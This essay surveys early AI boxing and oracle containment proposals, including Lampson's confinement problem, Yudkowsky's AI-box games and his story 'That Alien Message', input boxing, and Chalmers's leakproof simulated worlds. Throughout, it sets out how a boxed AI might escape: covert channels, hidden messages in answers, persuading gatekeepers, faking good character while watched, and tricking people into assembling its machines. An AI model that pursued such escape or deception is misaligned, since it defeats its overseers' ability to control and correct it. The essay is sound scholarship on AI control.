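# Information restriction in early AI boxing and oracle containment proposals

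## What it meant to box an oracle and withhold information from it

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through channels that its operators (the people who build, run and question it) allow. Information restriction means that the operators also limit what the AI can learn about the computer it runs on, about them and about the outside world. Between about 2008 and 2014, several philosophers and computer scientists developed versions of this idea and disagreed about whether it could contain an AI much more intelligent than its operators.

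Such a machine would be a superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who suggested the name "oracle", defined superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, expressly including social skills. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote his definition in their reference entry on the term. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used a graded scale in *The Singularity*. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers took his reason for expecting AI++ from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design a better machine, which would design a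 better one again. Anyone who accepted this argument had to plan for the possibility that a machine might become far more capable after its operators had boxed it.

An oracle looked more modest than a "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, or an AI that pursues its own goals in the world. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 oracle paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, the oracle has no physical manipulators and exchanges only text messages with people. The paper argues for preferring oracles because people would have to agree on very little. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own values into an autonomous AI, but they could all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in the box and answers accurately. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a survey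 of proposals for handling superintelligent machines, also reports the hope that an oracle might help people build an AI that is safe without a box.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued informally that even a system that only answers questions may need a box. As LessWrong's entry on oracles summarises his argument, very few of the beliefs a system could hold are correct, so a system that reliably reaches correct ones must have a process that selects them, and that process has a goal. More computing power would serve the goal, so an oracle might conclude that it could answer better if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. The argument moves rather quickly from selecting beliefs to selecting actions in the world, since a program could plausibly do a great deal of the first without doing the second. But the case for a box still holds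 if nobody can rule out such behaviour in advance.

### Two directions across the wall

A boxed system sends out its answers, along with any side effect of its computation that someone outside could detect. It takes in questions, any reference material the operators supply, and whatever it can infer from how they built it. Limiting what goes out reduces what the system can do to people, and limiting what comes in makes it harder for the system to target those effects.

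*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats limits on what an oracle can say and on what it can learn as "epistemic capability control", but rates them very differently. To limit what it can say, operators might permit only three answers: yes, no or undetermined. An oracle would then need much longer to persuade anyone to do anything. A probability to three significant figures would give more information per answer and reduce the need for follow-up questions, but it would also leave more room for a hidden message. Neither format stops an oracle from steering people with answers that look true.

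The paper presents withholding information from the oracle as less promising, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question and the operators could not tell how much. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that generates it. No algorithm computes this quantity in general, and a superintelligence would approximate it better than people can, so it would find patterns in a question that the questioner hadn't noticed. The paper describes one case in which ignorance would help, where operators put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie then succeeds only if all the oracles choose the same one, which is harder if none has information about the others' motives.

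The proposals would have operators withhold facts about the oracle's hardware and code, the operators themselves, and the wider world. Suppose the operators ask a boxed oracle which of two drug compounds to test, and suppose its goals would be better served outside the box. To steer the operators through its answer, it would need to know that they exist, that they will read the answer and act on it, and what persuades people. Chalmers pointed out that the better a system understands human psychology, the more ways it has of talking people into giving it access. To recommend a compound with a concealed second effect, the oracle would need to know what laboratories can make and what the compound would do once made. To bypass the answer altogether, for example by working its processor in a pattern that a nearby device picks up, it would need to know what it is running on and which of its operations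 have effects outside. Withholding these facts makes each route harder but can't guarantee that any is blocked, because a system can guess.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The literature on the outward direction is older and begins with ordinary software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. If the service did its job badly, the customer would have the wrong outputs as evidence, but if it secretly passed the data to its owner, the customer would generally see no sign of it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

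Lampson listed possible leaks, starting with the most obvious. The service can write the data to a file that its owner opens later. It can encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It can also use the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once. Opening the file makes it unavailable and closing it makes it available again, so an accomplice program that keeps trying the file can read one bit at a time. Finally, the service can vary the balance between its computing and its input and output, so that another program on the same machine can read the message from changes in performance. This channel is slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the message through reliably as long as the effect was not zero.

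Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds of channel: storage that an outside program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and "covert" channels, such as the load on the system, that nobody designed to carry information. His remedies all require that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Given that rule, total isolation would be sufficient, but he thought it quite impractical because the program could not call any other program. He preferred "masking", in which the customer decides what the program may put into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Customers willing to accept some leakage could instead limit its rate. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

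Much of the later advice on boxing resembles Lampson's rules. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting the oracle after each run, which amounts to Lampson's ban on memory. It also permits only three answers, which limits how much the oracle can communicate, as a bill with very few possible totals would. A boxed oracle differs from Lampson's service in two ways that matter for information restriction. It starts without an accomplice outside, whereas the service has the owner who wrote it and is waiting for the leaked data. And to recruit an accomplice, the oracle needs some idea of who is there.

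The second difference concerns the inward flow, which Lampson set aside because he thought designers already knew how to control it well enough. The customer grants the service access to certain items and refuses it the rest. A list of permissions is adequate for a program that has only the facts it reads, but much less adequate for a system that can infer a file's contents from the questions people ask about it.

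### The AI-box role-plays

When proposals for information restriction appeared, the best-known argument against boxes was already about persuasion. Yampolskiy traces the idea of confining superhuman machines and studying their output to the engineer Eric Drexler, and counters it with a thought experiment by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge imagined a person locked at home with limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

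Yudkowsky turned a similar argument into a game. A sceptic says that no AI could talk him into releasing it, since he can always say no. Yudkowsky then plays the AI and the sceptic plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages in a private channel for at least two hours. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list notice, Yudkowsky (2002) named his first two opponents as Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July.

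After those two games Yudkowsky published a protocol for future ones. The person playing the AI may offer the gatekeeper anything within the fiction but nothing of real value outside it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may otherwise resist however he likes, including by dropping out of character. Release must be voluntary, so it does not count if the gatekeeper is tricked into typing the words or accepts the blueprint of a machine that a real AI could use to escape. Both players must keep everything secret except the result. The secrecy was deliberate, because onlookers who do not know what persuaded the gatekeeper cannot say that it would never have persuaded them.

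Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games. According to *AI-box experiment*, an encyclopedia article, he later played three more and lost two, which matches the three releases in five games reported by both Yampolskiy and the companion oracle paper. Yampolskiy credited Yudkowsky with doing more than any other researcher to discredit the AI box. But five unpublished conversations are a small basis for that claim, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The results do count against the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to say no will keep saying it, since even a human persuader sometimes won release.

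The games provide no evidence about information restriction, because a human being played the AI. Yudkowsky knew what frightens and flatters people, that a gatekeeper was reading, and what sort of person volunteers for such a game. The protocol also lets the AI player decide how the fictional AI was built and what any test of it shows, so he cannot be ignorant of its hardware or history. Yudkowsky was a weak persuader compared with a real superintelligence, but he was far better informed than an oracle that had never encountered a human sentence. These differences bias the games in opposite directions, and neither varied across the five games, so the results cannot show which is larger. Vinge's prisoner has the same defect as evidence, because the prisoner is "yourself" and already knows what masters are like.

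A fair test would need a player who could reason well but knew nothing about people, which no human could be. So arguments for or against keeping an oracle ignorant had to rest on theory, including a theory of where the oracle's abilities would come from.

### How the authors expected AI to be built

Chalmers set out the options for creating AI most fully. People might emulate a human brain neuron by neuron, evolve a population of programs through variation and selection, write an AI directly, "perhaps complete with a database of world knowledge", or build a learning algorithm that becomes intelligent when exposed to the right sort of environment. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the others. He had been blunter in a talk the year before. According to a blog report, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he called direct programming "really hard" and learning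 "still hard", and said simulated evolution was "where my money is".

These preferences were reasonable at the time. Evolution was the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and it had done so without foresight, which suggested that engineers with foresight could do it faster. Past results gave little reason to favor one approach over another, since by Chalmers's account artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning had all gone through optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Nobody in 2010 had produced anything like general competence by training a program on text, so there was little reason to list that approach. His paper discusses human writing as something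 to keep away from the system.

Good's argument supported the same view. If a machine becomes superintelligent by redesigning itself, its growth depends on its skill at design, and knowing many facts about human beings does not obviously help with that. Chalmers allowed that the process might in principle start from a system well below human level, provided it could improve itself. In Yudkowsky's plan for a benevolent AI, as Yampolskiy describes it, a self-improving "seed AI" would study human nature to work out what humanity wants. The machine would already be capable when it began studying people, so its capability would not come from them.

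*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* does not predict which method would succeed. But in discussing rules for controlling an oracle, it describes how programmers might define concepts by hand, beginning with space and time, so that the machine correctly understands its physical location and the consequences of its actions. This is hard to reconcile with information restriction, because a rule such as "stay inside the box" works only if the system has some notion of the box, and the box is among the things other precautions would hide from it.

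For the most part, though, withholding information seemed to sacrifice little capability under this view of AI. If intelligence comes from a well-chosen algorithm, from selection in a simulated world or from repeated self-redesign, builders can decide separately whether to include facts about humanity. Chalmers's database of world knowledge is an optional addition to the program, and the 2012 oracle paper later assumed a similar "knowledge module", a read-only store of background information kept apart from the rest of the machine. Someone who thought of AI this way could propose leaving the store empty and still expect a capable oracle.

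## 2008: how much a boxed mind could infer from very little data

Withholding information from a boxed machine protects nobody if the machine can infer what was withheld. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *That Alien Message*, a short story published that May, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do this from far less data than most people would think necessary. Readers spend most of the story on the machine's side without realising it.

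### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are spread across the galaxy, and the changes appear at regular intervals only from Earth. People record each "bright" or "dim" as one bit and start looking for patterns.

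They find patterns within minutes. The first two groups of 32 bits differ in only 7 places, and the third group closely resembles the second. After 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the sequence begins to repeat approximately, and the 513th group differs from the first in 6 places. So the message seems to be a grid with 512 cells to a row and four 8-bit numbers in each cell. On average, a cell resembles its neighbour in the same row more closely than its neighbour in the next row. An ordinary picture would not produce this difference, which counts against the obvious guess that the grid is a picture by creatures that see four primary colours. The stars stop after 256 rows, which take about a month and a half. The total is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, about the size of a small photograph.

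After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from, researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

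Ten years after the first grid, a second arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, and that none of the leading cellular automata is right. Physicists now look for laws of motion. From the third grid, ten years later, they learn about acceleration and have to make a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as they predicted.

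Yudkowsky pauses the story to draw a moral, then reveals that the grids are frames of a video. The aliens showing it run our universe as a simulation on their computer, and humanity is in the position of the boxed AI. Half a billion years pass for humanity in three alien days, so we think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, and the ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second for them.

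Millennia later, people work out that some of the objects are aliens making signs with their tentacles, trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humanity concludes that its operators are not very bright, begins to model their psychology and decides to look stupid. A million years after that, the aliens explain how to reply. Humanity needs about half an hour of alien time to learn how they think and talk them into granting internet access. It then works out the alien equivalent of protein folding, orders molecules from alien laboratories and pays an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials that arrive in the post. The contents assemble themselves into microscopic machines, and humanity escapes.

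### What one bit can do

The moral in the middle of the story includes a claim that people still argue over. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes's rule and watched through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would be "under direct consideration". The machine "might guess it from the first frame" if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

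He also conceded that inference has limits. A redundant message conveys no more information than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

This last limit follows from simple algebra. Suppose that the next bit will be 1 with probability p, and that each hypothesis definitely predicts either 1 or 0. A 1 eliminates the hypotheses that predicted 0, which have total probability 1 − p, and a 0 eliminates the rest, which have total probability p. The average probability eliminated is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. An unlikely bit can eliminate more than half. If p is one eighth, a 1 eliminates seven eighths of the probability, but it occurs only one time in eight, and the average is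 about 22 percent.

Because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, 33 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among the eight billion alive. In a computer's memory, 33 bits is just over four typed characters. A hundred-character question occupies 800 bits, and even if nine tenths of them are redundant, the remaining 80 could specify a person twice over. The same arithmetic applies to a system's output. An oracle restricted to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could transmit 33 bits in 21 answers. Yudkowsky complained that people move from "there is a limit" to "the limit must be a modest one", and pointed out that a supernova's power output has a limit too. Operators may make the same mistake when they hear that a channel is narrow and assume it is harmless.

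But the 33 bits single out a person only for someone who already has a list of people. A machine that does not know people exist must use some of its data to discover that they do, and how much it needs depends on how probable it considered a world with people beforehand.

Yudkowsky's standard for this was Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of inference that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and favours the simpler ones. In the usual version, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting probability. A hypothesis whose program is 20 bits longer than its rival's must predict the data about a million times better to become equally probable. Half a megabyte contains over four million bits, so that much data could in principle make a complicated hypothesis more probable than a simple one. He asked readers to imagine infinite computing power, enough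 to simulate every universe with simple physics and pick out those containing an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order.

### Correlation, computing power and experience

Correlation seems to be the limit conceded by Yudkowsky that is most useful to someone designing a box. A reader of *That Alien Message* objected in 2008 that a video of a falling rock could not reveal human psychology, because any number of alien species might equally well have filmed it. Another reader replied that the correlation would not be exactly zero, since a world's physics constrains the minds that live in it, but agreed that a machine would need more direct data, such as conversation, to manipulate anyone.

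In the story, humanity infers the aliens' physics from a few frames and their psychology from watching them try to communicate, but it can manipulate them only once they open a channel for replies. The aliens would have been much safer if they had shown only falling rocks, but the box would then have been useless to them. An oracle has to receive questions, and anyone who understands even a request to say which of two drug compounds to test can infer that the operators can make compounds, don't know the answer and care which one works.

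Limited computing power is a more serious problem for the argument than Yudkowsky's tone suggests. Solomonoff induction is impossible to carry out, and even a crude imitation that tried every program 1,000 bytes long would have to run 2 to the power of 8,000 of them, vastly more than any physical computer could. A real machine has to choose which hypotheses to try, and the theoretical limit doesn't show how well it will choose. Yudkowsky partly admitted this. He wrote that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come remotely close to using its data efficiently. But he argued that a mind could fall far short of the limit and still learn far more than we expect, as the humans in the story do.

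The humans in the story succeed because Yudkowsky wrote it that way, so their success is not evidence for his claim. One early reader asked for a proof of concept in which a limited version of Solomonoff induction would be given a few frames to see what it produced. Yudkowsky replied that an AI capable of this would either be friendly already or kill everyone, which may be true but leaves the claim untested. The following year, another reader suggested that the missing proof was a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell, which had found conserved quantities in measurements of moving objects. Critics pointed out that the researchers had chosen a clean system, measured the right variables and told the program what kind of law to look for. Yudkowsky agreed that the program did not support his claim.

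The story's opening steps have real counterparts. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, reported on a method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal the number and size of a message's dimensions. His example was the picture that the Arecibo radio telescope beamed into space in 1974 as 1,679 bits, a number that factorises only as 23 × 73. In 2022 a LessWrong user posted a file of supposedly alien data, which a short program had generated, and gave readers two weeks to work out its origin, which they did in two days. But these readers knew how people write programs and store numbers, and knew there was a puzzle to solve.

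Finding structure is also easier than finding meaning. Suppose a file contains an instrument reading every 20 bytes. A good analyst could discover the spacing, notice that successive readings are similar, and compress the file accordingly. But to learn that the readings are temperatures, the analyst would need something that links the numbers to heat.

The humans in the story have a great deal of this background. They have telescopes, calculus, theories of evolution and thousands of years of physics from a world they can touch. A commenter named Caledonian made this point in 2008, arguing that Einstein's mind could work as it did only because a rich world had supplied it with data since birth, and that the same mind would go mad in a fast computer that showed it one frame every ten years. In the text, Yudkowsky offers a partial answer, arguing that mathematicians who had never seen three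 dimensions projected onto two would still have invented vector spaces and projections, and would have needed calculus for other purposes. That seems right for mathematics, which can proceed without observation, but it does less to explain how a mind with no experience of any world would know which parts of mathematics to try first. Jacob Cannell replied to the story in 2010 with a proposal to raise AIs in simulated worlds. Researchers have since tested whether language models can infer facts that developers withheld from their training data.

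### The dispute over the falling apple

In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the webcam claim in detail. The physicist took it to mean that a superintelligence would assign high probability to Newtonian gravity after seeing three frames of a falling apple, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. This reading is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledged a weaker reading, in which the machine merely invents the equations while playing with mathematics. But titotal found that uninteresting, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and cared instead about whether the machine could use what it had learned.

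titotal granted that the first few frames would teach the machine a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift further than points near its edge, and some markings vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A machine could infer from this that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that speed can change. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steadily accelerating apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty. A camera with 400 megapixels records no more than a toy one if the lens cap is on.

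The attraction between objects is also far too weak for a webcam to detect. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the law. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force is under three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently because it does not divide the force by the apple's mass, but the conclusion still holds. A light breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure this attraction in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a massive lead ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the draught, a setup that would not appear in a video by chance.

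Without such an experiment, many theories fit the frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton, the machine would have to postulate an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. The spaceship is an awkward example of a rival theory, though, because Einstein developed general relativity from the idea that gravity and steady acceleration are indistinguishable from inside. titotal then disclosed that the article's two illustrations, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A boxed machine would have to take seriously the possibility that its own frames were faked in the same way.

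Several commenters thought titotal had underrated how much a picture contains. They argued that a real photograph has shadows, refraction in water droplets and slight colour fringes from the lens, and that a machine might work from light to electromagnetism and then to relativity. In reply, titotal said that an ordinary camera records only total red, green and blue at each point, which is much less information than a full spectrum. Others argued that because somebody took the picture, the laws of physics must permit beings who build cameras and AIs, which rules out many simple toy worlds.

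In an exchange about simplicity, one commenter pointed out that observations matching Newton's inverse-square law would fit general relativity equally well, so they could not favour either theory. If both theories predict the same pixels, their relative probability depends entirely on how probable each was beforehand, and a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations as simple as Newton's. titotal replied that Newton's law takes fewer symbols, and that general relativity looks natural only to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, as Einstein did. The commenter largely accepted the second point and declined to defend the three-frame claim.

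Another commenter estimated that the laws of modern physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, whereas a few images contain megabytes of data. But a hypothesis that predicts pixels must also specify a planet, an apple, a camera and how the camera turns light into numbers, and this part could be much longer than the laws. A machine that weighed hypotheses by total length might then choose false laws that made the rest shorter to describe.

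Yudkowsky's hedged claim probably still holds, because a machine working through simpler mathematics could have general relativity among its hypotheses whether or not it ever saw an apple. For the same reason, the claim is poor evidence about boxing. An escape plan requires beliefs reliable enough to act on, and titotal made a good case that some of these depend on suitable observations, however intelligent the observer. But titotal also warned against taking much comfort from this, since no real AI would be restricted to two or three frames.

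### Counting bits to build a box

If each bit of input can help a system only a limited amount, operators might try to give it fewer bits than it needs to escape. Proponents of information-theoretic boxing, or "input boxing", later developed this idea. They relied on a theorem about devices that control physical systems, which Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*.

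The theorem measures uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, the number of bits needed on average to specify that state. Let ΔH_open be the largest reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve without observing the system, and let I be the number of bits it learns about the state by observing. The reduction it can achieve with observation, ΔH_closed, then obeys

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

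Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the result with a two-state system, like a switch that is equally likely to be up or down. The controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If it acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be up or down afterwards, so the uncertainty remains one bit. If it looks first, it can always get the switch into the down position, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, calls the two kinds of policy "blind" and "sighted". It also applies the result in reverse, concluding that a policy that beats every blind one must have information about the state it started from.

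Input boxing tracks how much information the system has. The total starts with its training data and anything else its builders put into it. Observations add to the total and actions subtract from it. The system counts as boxed as long as the total is below I_X, the amount of information required for the least demanding way of escaping. Proponents assume that the system reasons perfectly and extracts everything its data contain, so the guarantee is supposed to hold however intelligent it becomes. If this worked, it would answer Yudkowsky even if a boxed mind could infer as much from very little data as he claimed.

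It depends on operators being able to measure what the system learns. Nearby voices can shake a camera slightly, and magnetic fields can disturb its image, so even a single poor sensor may supply data that nobody intended. The operators must also know I_X, but the definition gives them no way to calculate it for a real building with people in it. A system that lacks three of the bits it needs could still escape, because it has a one in eight chance of guessing them correctly.

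The theorem is also too weak to secure a box. It limits how much observation can add to blind action, but blind action may be enough. Someone who can push the switch down, instead of only flipping it, doesn't need to look at it first. Entropy also doesn't measure how important information is. Learning which of two buttons opens the door provides exactly one bit, the same as learning which of two identical lamps is on.

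A small amount of information can enormously increase a system's influence. If a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million bits of instructions, a system that has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one that knows it gets the full million. Proponents of input boxing reply that a password is valuable only for the further information it gives access to, which the operators would also restrict. This reply works for a password to a library, but less well for a password to a machine that obeys instructions, because the system might work out useful instructions by reasoning from what it already knows.

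A box with so little information in it would not be much use anyway, since a system cannot advise on drug compounds without information about chemistry. Proponents therefore suggest withholding only the information that bears on dangerous courses of action, though they accept that this gives up the guarantee.

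## 2009 and 2010: simulated worlds that contain no information about ours

Builders who want to keep a machine from learning about people could put it in a simulated world, where it could observe, experiment and become intelligent without encountering any facts about humans. Chalmers proposed this in October 2009, in a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York, and developed the idea the following year in *The Singularity*. Jacob Cannell, then new to LessWrong, made a related proposal in 2010, though his simulated world was nearly a copy of ours. Both wanted to keep the inhabitants from learning of their operators, but they differed greatly in what else they would let the inhabitants know.

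### Why information must not leak in

Chalmers distinguished internal constraints on an AI, which concern its design and above all its values, from external constraints, which concern its relations with us. Builders who had tried to make a system benign would still want to check that it was benign before giving it free access to our world. Checking a system with a robot body would be risky, because it would compete with people for space and energy and could physically hurt them. So he suggested creating AI in virtual worlds, where it could do as it liked without acting directly on our world. People could study its behaviour and internal processing in many environments before deciding whether to let it out.

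Ideally the virtual world would be "leakproof", with laws under which nothing an inhabitant did could lead outside. In the film *The Matrix*, by contrast, people can leave a simulation by taking a red pill. In principle the inhabitants of a leakproof world could go on designing more intelligent successors until the simulation contained an AI++, while people outside watched to see whether the inhabitants were benign.

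Chalmers then conceded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because a simulation that had no effect on us would be useless. At a minimum we have to observe it, and the information that gets out affects whoever is observing. This matters because people outside would presumably keep some means of connecting the inhabitants to the internet or to robot bodies, since many of the benefits of AI+ depend on such access. An inhabitant could therefore get someone outside to make the connection, and leave without breaking any law of its world.

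An AI+ that knew about us and could talk to us might describe the diseases it would cure and point out how many people would die in the coming days if it stayed inside. An AI++ could work out how human minds function and choose the messages most likely to get it released. Chalmers concluded that an AI++ that could communicate with people would get out if it wanted to.

Forbidding conversation would not be enough. He argued that an AI++ with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology and then behave in whatever way would lead the people watching to release it. If it had read enough novels and court reports, for example, it would know what people take as signs of good character, and could display them for as long as it suspected it was being watched. The operators could then mistake skilled acting for evidence that it was benign.

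Chalmers therefore wanted builders to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They should not communicate with the inhabitants or give them information about people. He expected the simulated world to provide whatever experience a mind needs to become intelligent.

Some information gets in anyway, because people design the world and an inhabitant can draw inferences from the design. If the world's physical constants were round numbers in base ten, for instance, an inhabitant might guess that the designers count in tens. Chalmers advised builders to remove such quirks, along with any hint that the world has a designer, but he expected an AI++ to find some they had missed. In a footnote he imagined an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would search their world for flaws that revealed its creators' weaknesses.

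His last objection to his own scheme is the hardest to answer. Even in a world without quirks, an AI++ might devise ways out by imagining several kinds of designer that could exist, asking what each would be likely to reward, and acting accordingly. Builders can't prevent this by withholding facts about our world, because the plan doesn't use any. It would probably be a poor plan, though, because an AI++ that knew nothing about people would have to spread its efforts over an enormous range of imaginable designers, and much of what might win over one kind would mean nothing to another.

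Chalmers called the leakproof world an unattainable ideal and thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape a virtual world almost certainly would. He still thought the ideal worth approximating for early systems. AI and AI+ would be worse than a superintelligence at finding flaws and guessing who was watching, so people could reasonably expect at least an initial period to observe them without giving them control over our world. He judged this approach almost certainly safer than building AI with physical bodies. By his estimate, however, the step from AI+ to AI++ might take decades or only years, so the initial period could be short unless something slowed the AIs down.

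### The maxims, in 2009 and 2010

According to Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, Chalmers's talk gave a shorter version of the same advice as four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. Wood also quoted him as saying that the "key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in".

The list in the paper has seven maxims:

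1. Start with AI based on human beings, if that is possible.
2. Otherwise, give the AI human-friendly values.
3. Make the first AIs averse to building successors.
4. Proceed slowly.
5. Keep early AI inside simulated worlds.
6. Allow no red pills.
7. Let in as little information as possible.

"No external input" had become "minimize input", which fits the paper's admission that the design of a world always conveys something about the designers.

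Wood also reported that the inhabitants must not be able to discern our reactions to what they do, a condition the list leaves out. If the inhabitants noticed that discussing escape always led the operators to intervene, they would learn that someone was watching and what that someone disliked, even though nobody had sent them a message. Operators who observed but never reacted would avoid this, but they could not correct anything.

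This creates a difficulty for the second maxim. Where AI comes from learning or evolution, Chalmers proposed to influence its values by rewarding certain actions or selecting for them. But if people decide which actions to reward, every reward carries information about what people want. Enough rewards to give a system human-friendly values would also reveal to it a good deal about human preferences. The operators could leave all the selection to the simulated environment, but then they would have little control over the resulting values. Chalmers warned that systems evolved to reproduce are not especially likely to defer to another species.

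The values themselves raise a similar problem. Chalmers wanted builders to instil values that included human survival, human well-being and obedience to human commands. A system that has never heard of humans can't value their survival specifically. At best it could acquire a general concern for other minds, and its builders would have to hope that this concern extended to humans once it encountered them.

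His first preference was human-based AI, made by enhancing people or emulating their brains, because he considered it the approach most likely to produce familiar values. An emulated person would already understand human psychology as well as anyone, so this approach can't be combined with keeping the AI ignorant of people. This doesn't contradict the last maxim, because he proposed the leakproof world for AI that is not based on humans.

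Readers of Wood's report raised other doubts. Martin Budden thought intelligence would evolve faster if it interacted with the real world, and that a mind raised without us might be too alien to deal with. He also expected such a mind to see us as its jailers, whereas one that had grown up talking to us might see us as dim-witted parents and feel some affection. gwern doubted that operators could leave a simulation alone, since a virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data and maintenance. He added that ordinary programs have often detected that they were running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one.

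The last comparison is suggestive but not very close. The people who write such programs know how a real machine behaves and can look for differences. A mind that began inside the simulation would have no real machine for comparison, so it would have to find something wrong with its world using only evidence from inside it.

### Minds that would find no brains

The computer that runs a virtual world limits the speed and capacity of everything in it, including any AI that tries to improve itself. Chalmers noted that simulating something like an entire physical world would take an enormous amount of processing, and that simulating the microphysics of a brain would strain resources far more than other forms of AI would.

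He described a design that needed less computation, in which one process simulates a world with simple physics and a separate process runs the minds. Many virtual worlds already worked this way. In a computer game, the code that makes a stone fall is separate from the code that decides how a character reacts to it. A character that looked inside its own head would find only what the game's artists had put there, not the code that makes its decisions.

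Inhabitants of such a world would presumably never find their "brains", however thoroughly they investigated their bodies. Chalmers expected them to adopt some form of Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is distinct from the physical body. They would be right, in the sense that nothing in their physics produces their thoughts. The philosopher Richard Brown later pointed out that they would reach the same conclusion even if they were not conscious. Chalmers agreed, and suggested the name "process dualism" for a view that requires only two different kinds of process.

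This design keeps the inhabitants from learning about the hardware without requiring builders to censor facts about it, because no experiment in the simulated world could examine the real processor. The inhabitants' thinking would still affect that processor and might accidentally produce some effect outside, but they would have no instrument that could detect it.

The drawback is that the inhabitants could not easily improve themselves, because they would have no access to their own cognitive processes. They might build computers in their world and design AI on those, but that AI would also run inside the simulated physics, with the limits of speed and capacity that the design was meant to avoid. Chalmers thought that builders would have to give the minds a special way to monitor and reprogram their own processes to make self-improvement practical. This would give the minds much of the knowledge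 that the design had withheld.

Chalmers was willing to accept a limited intelligence explosion, because people could then examine early systems without worrying about a sudden explosion. If they disliked what they saw, they could leave the inhabitants in isolation. Switching off the simulation might be unacceptable, since it would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious, but the operators could slow its clock while they worked on other systems in other worlds. They could also remove the barriers in stages if the systems seemed good, starting with limited communication and later giving them bodies in our world and access to their own code. In a footnote, he suggested that the time for such decisions might come when the inhabitants began to design systems as intelligent as themselves.

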